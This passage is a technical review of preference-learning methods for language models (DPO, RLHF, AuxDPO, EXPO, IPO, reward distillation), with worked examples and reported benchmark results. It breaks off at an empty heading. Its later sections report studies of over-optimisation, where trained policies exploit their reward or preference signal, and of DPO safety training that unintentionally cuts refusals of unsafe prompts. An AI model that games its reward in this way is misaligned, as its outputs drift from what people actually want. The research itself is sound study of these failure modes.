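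A KL penalty can also have strong guarantees if the algorithm is made pessimistic in another way. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) shows that, when learning from fixed data with pessimistic reward estimates and a KL penalty, the number of samples needed to come within ε of the best penalised objective is roughly proportional to 1/ε. As with χPO, the data only has to cover the policy used as the benchmark well. Penalties with a strongly convex generator, such as chi-squared, achieve the same rate without pessimistic estimates or this coverage condition. The 1/ε rate is not comparable with χPO's 1/ε², because χPO's guarantee concerns the true reward with no penalty subtracted.

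For a language model, pessimistic estimates require a measure of how uncertain each response's reward is, which is hard to compute. One can therefore either estimate this uncertainty and keep the logarithm, or change the link and use the penalty in place of an uncertainty estimate.

KL is also more convenient. Unlike other penalties, it gives the same answer whether a developer applies it to tokens or to whole responses, and proofs that rely on KL may fail for other penalties. Latham and Moharrami use the curvature of the KL-penalised objective to show how accurately their method balances the interests of two groups. This curvature can vanish under a penalty that lets the policy assign some responses zero probability. In the running example with a chi-squared penalty and β below 0.2, the optimal policy always gives C, and small changes in the rewards do not alter the policy.

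Lambert makes a different argument for reverse KL, that reinforcement learning preserves a model's earlier knowledge better than supervised fine-tuning because it minimises a reverse KL divergence. This divergence is measured from the policy in training to the optimal policy. A chi-squared penalty would change the optimal policy, but a developer could still train towards that policy by minimising reverse KL, so the argument does not favour either penalty.

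## The view that a separate reward model should be kept

Researchers who would keep the explicit reward model accept the algebra behind DPO but doubt that it describes real training, where the network and the data are limited and the policy usually stops short of the optimum. DPO relies on this algebra because it treats the log ratios of the model being trained as the reward. RLHF fits the reward with one network and then looks for the best policy that another network can represent, without requiring that policy's log ratios to match the reward.

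### DPO as a projection

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* analyses DPO when the policy network cannot represent every policy. Each setting θ of the network's d parameters gives a policy π_θ and its implicit reward, and these implicit rewards form a curved surface of at most d dimensions. The space of all reward functions has one dimension for each prompt-response pair. These pairs vastly outnumber the parameters, so the true reward usually lies off the surface.

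With unlimited data, DPO chooses the point on the surface that minimises

Σ n(y, y′) KL( p*(y, y′) || p_θ(y, y′) ),

summed over all pairs of responses to all prompts. Here n(y, y′) is the number of times the dataset compares y with y′, p* is the true probability that labellers choose y, and p_θ is the probability that the implicit reward predicts. The proof is short. The average DPO loss on a pair is this KL divergence plus the entropy of the labellers' choices, which the policy cannot affect.

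DPO therefore projects the true reward onto the surface of implicit rewards, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If the true reward lies on the surface, the divergence can be zero for every pair and the weights do not matter. Otherwise the policy must get some preferences wrong, and which ones it gets wrong depends on the weights.

### An example with one parameter

The paper's smallest example modifies the running example so that the reference policy gives A, B and C a probability of one third each. The model has a single parameter θ, which makes their probabilities proportional to 1, exp(θ) and exp(−θ). At θ = 0 the model equals the reference. Any other value of θ raises one of B and C relative to A and lowers the other, so the implicit reward cannot rank both above A, even though both are better.

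Suppose β = 1 and labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model with the usual rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The dataset contains 50 comparisons of A with B, but only five of every other pair. DPO then converges to θ = 0.40.

| Preference | Comparisons of this pair | True probability | Probability predicted after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 50 | 73.1% | 59.9% |
| C over A | 5 | 88.1% | 40.1% |
| C over B | 5 | 73.1% | 31.0% |

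The common pair outweighs the other two, so DPO fits it moderately well and reverses the preferences on the others. The trained policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.32, 0.47 and 0.21. C, the best response, is now the least likely, and the expected reward has fallen from 1 to 0.895. If the dataset instead contains ten comparisons of each pair, with the same labeller preferences, DPO settles at θ = −0.43 and the expected reward rises to 1.17.

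More data or a better optimiser would not help, because the calculation already uses exact choice probabilities and the exact minimum of the loss. Poor coverage is not the cause either, since no probability ratio can exceed 3 here. The reversal does require the unequal counts. If both responses in each comparison came from the reference policy, as the theory of DPO usually assumes, the three pairs would be about equally common. But *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO can still miss the best available policy, even with unlimited comparisons sampled this way.

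### Why two-stage training can escape

An explicit reward model that can give each response any score would recover the true gaps from either dataset. The same three rewards explain the choices on every pair, so the counts affect only how precisely the model can estimate them. Policy training then maximises the penalised objective over θ. The maximum is near θ = −1, where A, B and C have probabilities 0.25, 0.09 and 0.66 and the expected reward is 1.42.

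The log ratios of this policy put B one point below A, although B's true reward is one point above A's. This happens because the model can make C common only by making B rare, and the gain from C outweighs the loss from B. The best policy in this family therefore has a badly wrong implicit reward, so a method that looks for an accurate implicit reward will not find that policy.

Two-stage training also guarantees that the expected reward does not fall below that of the reference policy, provided that the reference policy is in the policy family, the reward model is accurate on the responses the trained policy comes to favour, and reinforcement learning finds the maximum. The reference policy's penalty is zero, so its objective equals its expected reward. The best policy's objective is at least as high, and its penalty cannot be negative, so its expected reward is at least as high too. In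 practice neither the reward model nor the optimiser is perfect, as the over-optimisation results of Bai and colleagues showed.

### When the reward model is the weaker network

The explicit reward model can be misspecified too. Shi and colleagues compare the two methods under unlimited data and perfect optimisation, in four cases that differ in whether the policy and reward networks can represent their targets. We can illustrate these cases by applying the one-parameter restriction to the policy, the reward model, both or neither. The table uses the unbalanced dataset and gives the true penalised objective, which is 1 for the reference policy.

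| | Unrestricted reward model | Restricted reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted policy | RLHF 1.31, DPO 1.31 | RLHF 0.84, DPO 1.31 |
| Restricted policy | RLHF 1.15, DPO 0.84 | RLHF 0.84, DPO 0.84 |

If the policy is rich enough, DPO reaches the optimum, and a restricted reward model can only make RLHF worse. If only the policy is restricted, RLHF has the advantage. If both are restricted in the same way, the two methods perform equally well, because every policy is optimal for the reward given by its own log ratio. Reward training produces the log ratio of some policy in the family, and policy training then returns that policy.

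Shi and colleagues also consider online DPO, which can outperform both RLHF and ordinary DPO when the policy and reward networks have the same restriction. When only the policy is restricted, online DPO can fall short of RLHF, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its loss resemble the RLHF objective. If the two networks have different restrictions, neither method is consistently better.

Developers' choices vary, so they don't show which case is typical. InstructGPT used a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy, which makes a weak reward model plausible, but many later developers have started both networks from the same model.

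### AuxDPO

The misspecification paper proposes a repair, AuxDPO, that keeps one-step training. It starts from what two-stage training would do when β is large and the policy stays near the reference. The penalised objective is then approximately quadratic in the parameters, and its maximum is at

θ* = θ₀ + (1/β) F⁻¹ E_ref[ r(x, y) ∇log π_ref(y|x) ],

where θ₀ gives the reference policy and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the policy changes as the parameters move. In the one-parameter example, the average on the right is −1/3 and F is 2/3, so θ* is −0.5/β.

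The reward affects this result only through the average of r ∇log π_ref, so two rewards with the same average lead to the same policy, even if they differ by more than an offset. In the example, the gradient is 0 for A, 1 for B and −1 for C, so adding the same number to the rewards of B and C does not change the average. The true rewards (0, 1, 2) are therefore equivalent to (0, −0.5, 0.5), which the one-parameter model can represent as an implicit reward.

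AuxDPO finds this kind of adjustment during training. It gives each response in the dataset an extra trainable number δ and minimises

−log σ(β log u_w − β log u_l + δ_w − δ_l),

plus a penalty that keeps the average of δ ∇log π_ref near zero. In the example, δ = 0 for A and 1.5 for B and C, together with θ = −0.5, reproduces every choice probability exactly. The counts no longer matter, and the expected reward is 1.20 with either dataset. This is better than DPO but below the 1.42 that exact two-stage training would achieve, because the quadratic approximation is inaccurate at β = 1.

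The argument is weaker for large models. The constraint on δ is a system with one equation per trainable parameter and one unknown per response. If there are many more parameters than responses, δ = 0 is usually the only exact solution, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. The network can then also adjust the implicit reward of each training response almost independently, so misspecification may have little effect on the pairs in the data. For large models, the paper applies the constraint only approximately, one batch at a time, and adds a small term that pushes δ away from zero. The theory therefore does not fully explain any improvement in these models.

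The improvements are still considerable. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten possible answers per question. One group of models was trained on comparisons made from part of MMLU-Pro, and the other on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. DPOP is a variant of DPO that discourages lowering the probability of preferred responses.

| Method | Trained on MMLU-Pro (%) | Trained on UltraFeedback (%) |
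|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.37 | 25.37 |
| DPO | 46.60 | 27.06 |
| IPO | 47.17 | 31.73 |
| DPOP | 48.25 | 32.64 |
| AuxDPO | 51.95 | 39.26 |

In further tests on smaller models, AuxDPO clearly outperformed DPO when only the last layer or a small adapter was trainable. This fits the misspecification account, since fewer trainable parameters mean a smaller set of implicit rewards. AuxDPO raised peak memory on the busiest processors from about 29 to 82 GiB for the 8-billion-parameter model. None of the experiments includes two-stage RLHF, the method AuxDPO is meant to imitate, so they show that AuxDPO improves on DPO but not that it matches two-stage RLHF.

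Other direct methods reintroduce a second trained network. *IRPO* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains a discriminator to tell preferred responses from rejected ones and uses its output to set the required reward margin for each pair. Reward-model distillation goes further by fitting the policy's log ratios to the scores of explicit reward models.

### Explicit Preference Optimization

*Explicit Preference Optimization* also rejects DPO's substitution, but its alternative, EXPO, does not bring back a reward model. The paper objects to the policy that DPO aims for. It defines the ideal policy as one with probabilities proportional to the Bradley–Terry strengths, so that it gives responses in the same ratios as labellers choose them. In the running example, this policy is (0.090, 0.245, 0.665).

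Suppose the reference policy is already ideal on one prompt. DPO with β = 1 would then move the policy to (0.016, 0.117, 0.867). The paper proves, under mild assumptions, that if a loss from a family that includes DPO, IPO and f-DPO improves the policy on prompts where the reference is poor, it must move the policy away from the ideal on prompts where the reference was already ideal. Reducing β doesn't lead to the ideal policy either, because DPO then tends towards always giving the best response.

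RLHF with a perfect reward model would behave the same way, so the objection is to the KL-penalised objective rather than to one-step training. How serious the objection is depends on why labellers disagree. If 12% of them choose A over C because their tastes differ, a model that sometimes gives A serves those people, but if those choices are mistakes, imitating them makes the model worse.

EXPO has two versions. One minimises

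log(1 + π(y_l|x)/π(y_w|x)) − λ log π(y|x),

where the first term is averaged over comparisons and the second over responses y from the reference policy. The responses in the second term need no labels. The other version minimises the squared difference between π(y_w|x) / (π(y_w|x) + π(y_l|x)) and λ p_ref + 1 − λ, where p_ref is the same fraction computed for the reference policy. If the reference is already ideal, both versions leave it unchanged.

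The first term above is the DPO loss with β = 1 and a uniform reference, so log π acts as an implicit reward, although the paper presents EXPO as having none. The reference policy also matters more than the three-response example suggests. Suppose there are also a million nonsense responses, each with a reward of −5. Labellers would choose C over any one of them 99.9% of the time, yet the ideal policy would give the nonsense 99.8% of the total probability. A useful model therefore needs a λ above zero, or some other influence that keeps it near the reference.

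In a synthetic test with three responses and a very small λ, EXPO converged to the ideal policy, while DPO, IPO and f-DPO converged to a single response. On AlpacaEval 2 with a Llama 3 8B model, the squared-error version of EXPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 20.3%, compared with 16.7% for DPO and 13.3% for IPO. Its ordinary win rate was almost the same as DPO's (14.64% against 14.62%). The EXPO paper does not test the method against two-stage RLHF. It argues that most evidence for online training comes from comparisons with DPO and closely related methods, so a better offline loss might narrow the gap between offline and online training.

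Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, raise a related concern about poor reference policies. If the reference strongly favours a rejected response, the optimal policy may still favour it. In the original running example with β = 4, the optimum is (0.41, 0.32, 0.27), so the worst response remains the most common. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF then optimise different objectives. But the DPO loss still has the same ideal minimum as RLHF, and they acknowledge that the RLHF optimum also favours the rejected response. Their condition identifies cases where this shared optimum conflicts with the labellers' ranking. As a remedy, they add a constraint that favours giving the preferred response the higher probability.

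### Why a reward may be easier to learn

A different argument for two-stage training applies even if both networks have the same capacity. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) first prove that RLHF and one-step training have the same solution if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards and optimisation is exact. The result holds for any amount of data and any coverage, but with a reference policy it also requires that the policy network can represent the solution. They also argue that a reward model cannot contain more information about human preferences than the comparisons it was trained on, and that generating new responses does not add to that information.

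Their experiments nevertheless favoured two-stage training. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the same starting model and human comparisons for both methods. To avoid differences between optimisers, they trained every policy with the DPO loss. The offline version used the human comparisons directly. For the online version, they trained an explicit reward model on those comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, and used the summaries with the highest and lowest rewards as a new preference pair.

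GPT-4o preferred the online models' summaries more often, and the gap in win rate stayed at about 10–12 points when Swamy and colleagues reduced the amount of data. Online training also improved a policy that had already been through offline DPO, without any new human labels. The experiment matched the data, optimiser and number of training steps, but not total compute, because the online version also had to train the reward model and generate summaries. The result is not evidence against the DPO loss itself, since the online policies used that loss on pairs chosen by an explicit reward model.

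Several explanations fitted the results poorly. Both versions used the same loss and the same form of regularisation, so better regularisation could not explain the whole gap. Using nearly three times as many prompts barely changed the win rate, which counts against the idea that additional samples made optimisation easier. Online training also improved a policy already trained with DPO when all the training summaries came from one model, which counts against the idea that reward models benefited from more varied data.

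Swamy and colleagues propose instead that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. An explicit reward model only has to score finished text, while a policy's score for each token must reflect the value of everything that could follow it. If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, the reward model can learn a good rule from too little data to learn the policy directly. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards.

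If this explanation is right, the gap should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. In one test the models wrote two-word summaries, which require almost no planning, and online training improved the win rate by only about 1 point. In another, the reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary. Judging then requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online training did not improve the score in this test, but another pass of offline DPO raised it slightly, so the models had not reached a ceiling.

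Both results support the explanation, but two-word summaries may also leave less room for any method to improve. The explanation also predicts that the gap should vanish with unlimited data, but the experiments showed no sign of this within the available dataset. A later test with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once, challenges the idea that the difficulty of generation accounts for the gap.

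Shi and colleagues prove a result of the same kind for a constructed task in which the true reward depends on only k of d features and the training data consist of n comparisons. A reward learner designed to look for few relevant features has an estimation error of roughly (k log d)/n, while DPO's error is at least proportional to d/n. If ten of 10,000 features matter, then, ignoring constants, k log d is about 92, compared with 10,000 for d. DPO does worse because its parameterisation hides the reward's simple structure. The result applies to ordinary reward models only to the extent that their training also favours simple rules.

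### Direct comparisons

The best-known comparison of DPO and PPO, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. It tested both methods on dialogue and safety with Llama 2 7B, and on competitive programming with Code Llama 34B. It also tested iterative DPO, a form of online DPO in which the labels came from a reward model or, for programs, from test cases.

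| Task and measure | Fine-tuned only | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety, share of safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| APPS, introductory problems solved in five attempts | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, problems solved with ten submissions | 15.2% | 0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

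In direct comparisons of the dialogue models, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with the rest tied. PPO's safe responses were also more helpful than those of either DPO version.

The largest differences are in programming, but they are weak evidence about learned reward models because PPO's reward there came from test cases, which are almost always right. The dialogue result is more relevant. Iterative DPO closed about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO, which suggests that much of PPO's advantage came from scoring fresh responses rather than from the PPO algorithm.

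Xu and colleagues also showed how much a comparison depends on tuning. With a small batch size and no normalisation of advantages, PPO solved only 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, less than half as many as the model it started from. That result alone would have made PPO look useless for this task. Their best version of PPO also gradually updated the reference model during training, so its penalty differed from DPO's.

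In more recent results on small models, no method is consistently best. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reports average scores over eight kinds of task.

| Model | Before alignment | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-3B | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.94 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.33 | 6.45 | 6.23 |

PPO did better on one model and DPO on the other. Neither method moved the average score by more than 0.14 from its starting point, so these scores are a poor test of which learns more from preferences. Swamy and colleagues' experiment is more informative because it held the data and optimiser fixed and showed a clear difference. However, it covered only summarisation, and online training used more computation.

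## What happens to responses the preference data do not cover

If labellers compare only A and B in the running example, the DPO loss determines the odds between them but not the probability of C. At β = 1, the loss reaches its minimum of 0.582 when B is 1.63 times as likely as A, which is true of all three policies below.

| Policy (A, B, C) | Implicit reward of C minus A | KL(π \|\| π_ref) | Expected reward if C is worth 2 | Expected reward if C is worth −10 |
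|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.304, 0.496, 0.200 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 | −1.50 |
| 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 | 2.00 | 0.32 | 1.35 | −5.00 |
| 0.038, 0.062, 0.900 | 4.08 | 1.16 | 1.86 | −8.94 |

The identity between rewards and policies still holds, because each policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. The three rewards differ only in how they score C. An explicit reward model trained on the same comparisons would be equally unconstrained on C, because its loss does not include C either. In both cases, C's score depends on how a network generalises from A and B.

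The same freedom exists in real datasets, which contain a tiny fraction of the possible responses. Lowering the log probabilities of all the compared responses to a prompt by the same amount leaves the differences between them unchanged, and the freed probability can go to any other responses. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network moves probability this way. They fine-tuned a small recurrent network on one sequence of choices, then trained it on a single comparison in which that sequence was preferred. Under DPO, IPO and SLiC, both compared sequences became less likely and some unseen sequences gained substantial probability.

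### Other generators and explicit penalties

Changing the generator f leaves C's probability almost as unconstrained. The f-DPO loss requires β f'(u_B) − β f'(u_A) = 1, where u_A and u_B are the two probability ratios. If f' falls to minus infinity at zero, as f-DPO requires, both ratios can approach zero while still satisfying this equation, so C can take nearly all the probability. The chi-squared link is more restrictive because it requires u_B = u_A + 1, which keeps B at or above its reference probability, but C can still have any probability from 0 to 0.7. χPO's guarantee therefore relies on comparisons drawn from the reference policy, and these will eventually include every common response.

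An explicit penalty would remove most of this freedom. Suppose a developer adds a small multiple of KL(π || π_ref) to the DPO loss and estimates it from the policy's own responses. If the policy gives C 90% of the time, about 90% of the samples would be C, each with a log ratio of 1.5. Among policies with the right ratio between A and B, the KL divergence is lowest when C has a probability of 0.220, and a chi-squared term would be lowest at 0.239.

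Both terms keep C near its reference probability of 0.2, which is sensible when nothing is known about it. C is actually the best response and should have a probability of 0.529, but neither term provides that information. Learning it requires a comparison that includes C, or a network that happens to generalise correctly.

### Pairs that always go the same way

The DPO loss can also fail on responses that are in the data. If labellers always choose one response over another, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite reward gap between them. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out that the optimal policy then never gives the losing response, whatever the value of β.

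Labellers rarely all agree on a pair, but a small sample of their comparisons is often unanimous. In the running example, they choose C over A 88.1% of the time, so five comparisons all favour C with probability 53%. When that happens, the DPO loss on those comparisons keeps falling as the gap grows, so it has no minimum. With a larger β, the policy has to move less to produce a given gap, but the gap still grows. Many datasets contain only one comparison of each pair, so every pair in them looks unanimous.

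This problem leaves unseen responses even less constrained. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) consider a dataset in which no response appears twice and a policy that can set each response's probability separately. They prove that a policy minimises the DPO loss if and only if it never gives a rejected response and gives every preferred response a positive probability, however small. If the only comparison is one in which C beat A, a policy that gives A probability 0, B 0.999 and C 0.001 fits it perfectly. This policy nearly always gives B, which was never compared with anything, and C's probability has fallen from 0.2 to 0.001.

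The problem comes from fitting a logistic loss to too few labels. An explicit reward model trained on the same labels until its loss reached zero would also have infinite reward gaps, and no finite penalty, KL or otherwise, could offset them. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids this in practice because developers regularise the reward model and leave it underfitted. The rewards are then moderate, so the policy stays near the reference. DPO lacks this protection, although stopping training early can partly replace it.

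### IPO's finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed IPO to keep the gap finite. They start from a general objective, which is the average of Ψ(P(y preferred to y′)) minus β KL(π || π_ref). Here y comes from the policy, y′ comes from a fixed comparison policy, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If Ψ is the log odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, this is the RLHF objective. IPO instead sets Ψ(p) = p, so a response's reward is its average chance of winning, which cannot exceed 1. The resulting loss on one comparison is

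(log u_w − log u_l − 1/(2β))².

This is the squared loss from the family that Tang and colleagues unified, with β rescaled. It is smallest when the lead in log ratio is exactly 1/(2β), and it penalises both larger and smaller leads.

Suppose there are two responses, the reference policy gives each half the time, and labellers always prefer the first. The table shows the probability that each method's optimal policy gives the first response.

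| β | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.622 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.512 |

In a small experiment with three responses and one comparison of each pair, DPO converged to always producing the overall winner at every β tested, while IPO stayed closer to the reference as β rose. Another test used four responses with some cyclical preferences. One response beat each of the others 75% of the time. A second lost to two of the others 75% of the time but beat the third 99% of the time. At β = 0.1, IPO favoured the first response and DPO favoured the second.

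Fisch and colleagues use a chain of preferences to show a drawback of the fixed target. If y₁ beat y₂ and y₂ beat y₃ in the data, IPO gives y₁ a lead over y₃ of twice the target. Adding a comparison in which y₁ beat y₃ should strengthen the conclusion that y₁ is better, but it reduces the lead to 4/3 of the target, because IPO now fits that lead to the target too.

IPO does nothing about unseen responses. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that its optimum is unique if the comparisons cover every response the reference policy can give. They also give an example in which one of three responses never appears in the data and infinitely many policies minimise the loss. IPO keeps the KL penalty and the log-ratio reward, so if it succeeded, that would be evidence against the logistic loss rather than against the penalty or the reward.

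### Distilling an explicit reward model

Reward-model distillation also sets finite targets, but they can differ between pairs. Fisch and colleagues first train an explicit reward model on the comparisons, then train the policy to minimise

( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − β log u₁ + β log u₂ )².

The policy's implicit reward learns to match the differences in explicit reward between responses. If the training pairs include every possible pair of responses, the policy that minimises the loss is provably the optimal RLHF policy for r. The method therefore depends on the identity as much as DPO does, even though it keeps a reward model.

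Distillation pairs need scores from the reward model but no human labels, so a developer can include responses that no labeller has compared. Distilling on pairs that contain C would determine C's probability, and the result would be correct if the reward model scores C correctly. Distilling only on A and B would leave that probability undetermined. Fisch and colleagues suggest the preference dataset as the natural choice for distillation, but reusing it only removes the infinite gaps and does not cover any more responses.

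Their main experiment tested a different weakness, biased labels. They relabelled a dataset of Reddit summaries with an oracle reward model, which tended to favour longer summaries. They then chose training sets of 30,000 comparisons in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. On the sets where it won half the time or less, every distillation method achieved higher oracle reward than DPO and IPO. The best method on those sets used five reward models trained on subsets with different length biases. This design relied on knowing in advance that length caused the bias, and an ensemble made from checkpoints of a single reward model did not improve results.

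Without an artificial bias, the advantage was small. When a Gemini model compared the ensemble method's answers with DPO's on Anthropic's helpfulness data, it preferred the ensemble's in 49.7% of comparisons and DPO's in 46.9%. Distillation from a single reward model tied with DPO at 48.2% each.

The ensemble method also adds a penalty on KL(π_ref || π), which a developer can estimate from the reference policy's responses alone. In the example where only A and B are compared, a small penalty would keep C's probability at 0.2, as Cen and colleagues' pessimistic term does. Fisch and colleagues also tried adding the penalty to DPO without distillation, but this did not improve on the distillation methods.

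### "Mind the Gap" and the case for margins

A third change to the loss requires the preferred response to win by a margin. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove that, for some classes of models, a preference loss close to the lowest achievable gives no useful guarantee that a model ranks most pairs correctly. The result applies when the class can rank any given pair correctly, includes a model that scores everything zero, and cannot separate some pairs of responses, such as near-synonyms, by more than a tiny amount. On such a pair, scoring both responses zero gives almost the lowest achievable loss but can still count as a ranking error.

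The theorem applies to both explicit reward models and DPO, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Mohri and Zhong also derive the relation between reward and policy for a family of Bregman penalties that includes KL, so they do not dispute the identity.

The result is narrower than their summary, which says that driving the loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. Under the logistic loss, each misranked pair has a loss of at least log 2, or 0.693, so an average loss of 0.1 leaves at most about 14% of pairs misranked, and a loss of zero leaves none. The theorem concerns only how far the loss is from its lowest achievable value, which may itself be high. It also does not apply to a network that can multiply its scores by any factor, since such a network can make the score gap in any correctly ranked pair arbitrarily large. For these networks, Mohri and Zhong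 prove that the guarantee holds again on finite data without contradictions, because the reward gaps can grow without limit, which is the divergence IPO was designed to prevent.

Their remedy replaces −log σ(z), where z is the gap in implicit reward, with −log σ(z − γ) for a positive margin γ. A misranked pair then has a loss of at least log(1 + exp(γ)), which gives a guarantee without requiring every pair to be separable. They interpret IPO's target as a built-in margin. But a margin distorts the recovered reward. In the running example at γ = 1, true gaps of 1 and 2 would become 1.65 and 2.88. The modified loss also depends only on compared responses, so it does not constrain C.

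SimPO uses a fixed margin, which would force a model to separate synonyms. SA-DPO instead makes the margin proportional to the difference in meaning between the two responses. The table gives the share of held-out UltraFeedback comparisons that a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model ranked correctly.

| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| More distinct half | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| More similar half | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
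| Most similar fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |

A separate reward model scored SA-DPO's answers higher than DPO's in 58.5% of comparisons with Qwen2.5-7B. The theory does not fully explain these gains. In a test on 100 pairs of near-synonyms, SA-DPO ended with a larger reward gap than DPO (about 6.3 against 1.7), although it is meant to relax the separation of such pairs. When two responses have nearly the same meaning, the margin is close to zero and the SA-DPO and DPO losses are almost identical, so some other difference in training may be responsible.

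### When preferred responses become less likely

DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred responses it trains on. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It can happen because the loss decreases as the gap between the log probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses grows, even if both probabilities fall.

Displacement can be correct. In the running example, labellers usually prefer response B to A, but B still becomes slightly less likely at the optimum. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Importance of Online Data* that displacement should happen when the data contain only mediocre responses and the network generalises correctly to better ones. They also show that without such generalisation, DPO can raise the probability of bad responses instead.

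Rafailov and colleagues give another harmless cause. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy π_ref on the preferred responses, so those responses resemble samples from π_ref. Over such samples, the average of log(π/π_ref) is −KL(π_ref || π), which is zero at the start of training and negative once π differs from π_ref.

Razin and colleagues looked for harmful cases in the simplest possible setting. They fine-tuned models to answer with a preferred word, then ran DPO on a single prompt with one preferred and one rejected word. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

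| Model | Preferred / rejected | Probability of preferred word | Words of different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes / No | 0.96 → 0.27 | – |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.77 | – |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

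When the two words had opposite meanings, the probability went mainly to variants of the preferred word, such as the same word in lower case. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to words with a different or opposite meaning.

Training a model with DPO to prefer No over Never can make Yes more likely relative to No, because of how the model scores tokens. A language model represents the text so far as a vector and scores each possible next token by the inner product of this vector with the token's own vector. DPO moves the text vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. Suppose one coordinate measures agreement, with Yes at 1, No at −1 and Never at −2. No minus Never is then +1, so training moves the text vector towards agreement, which favours Yes over No.

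For longer responses, Razin and colleagues used the model's internal vectors to score how similar the two responses in a comparison are. They trained models on groups of 512 comparisons with different scores. The probability of the preferred responses fell more in groups with higher scores, and rose in the groups with the lowest scores. Earlier work had proposed that the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other caused the effect, but that number did not predict it.

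The most serious result is that safety training with DPO can make models refuse fewer unsafe prompts. Razin and colleagues had each model write two answers to each unsafe prompt, then trained it on these pairs, with refusals preferred to other answers. The share of training prompts refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so training favoured one refusal over another, and some of the probability moved to harmful answers.

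Training on only the 5% of comparisons with the lowest length-normalised similarity scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often harmless in general instruction training, where DPO has worked well.

These results count against training on near-identical pairs and show that networks can generalise badly to responses outside the data. They do not bear on the identity or the KL-penalised objective, because the harmful policies were far from anything that objective would favour if the reward came from people who wanted refusals. Data from a different model cannot explain the results either, because each model generated its own pairs. IPO also displaced preferred words in the single-word tests, so a finite target does not prevent displacement.

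### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues found that over-optimisation also affects DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

As the policies moved further from the reference, their win rates rose and then fell. With weak penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after training on only a quarter of the data, then deteriorated as their KL divergence kept growing. The smallest model deteriorated soonest. At the same β, IPO stayed closer to the reference than DPO and deteriorated less, which is consistent with its finite target. The training loss predicted quality poorly for all three methods.

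A formula that earlier researchers had fitted to RLHF also fitted these results:

win rate ≈ d(a − b log d), with d = √KL(π || π_ref),

where a and b are constants fitted to each case. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the match does not show that the two kinds of over-optimisation have the same cause. The curves also cannot separate errors on unseen responses from overfitting to the compared ones. Correcting for length did not remove the decline, so the models were exploiting more than a preference for long summaries.

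Win rates showed the same hump when plotted against the fall in the preferred responses' log ratios, rising with some displacement and declining with more. The curves show that setting β in the DPO loss is a weak substitute for measuring and limiting the KL divergence during training. They do not justify restoring the reward model, because RLHF has the same problem.

### What fresh samples add

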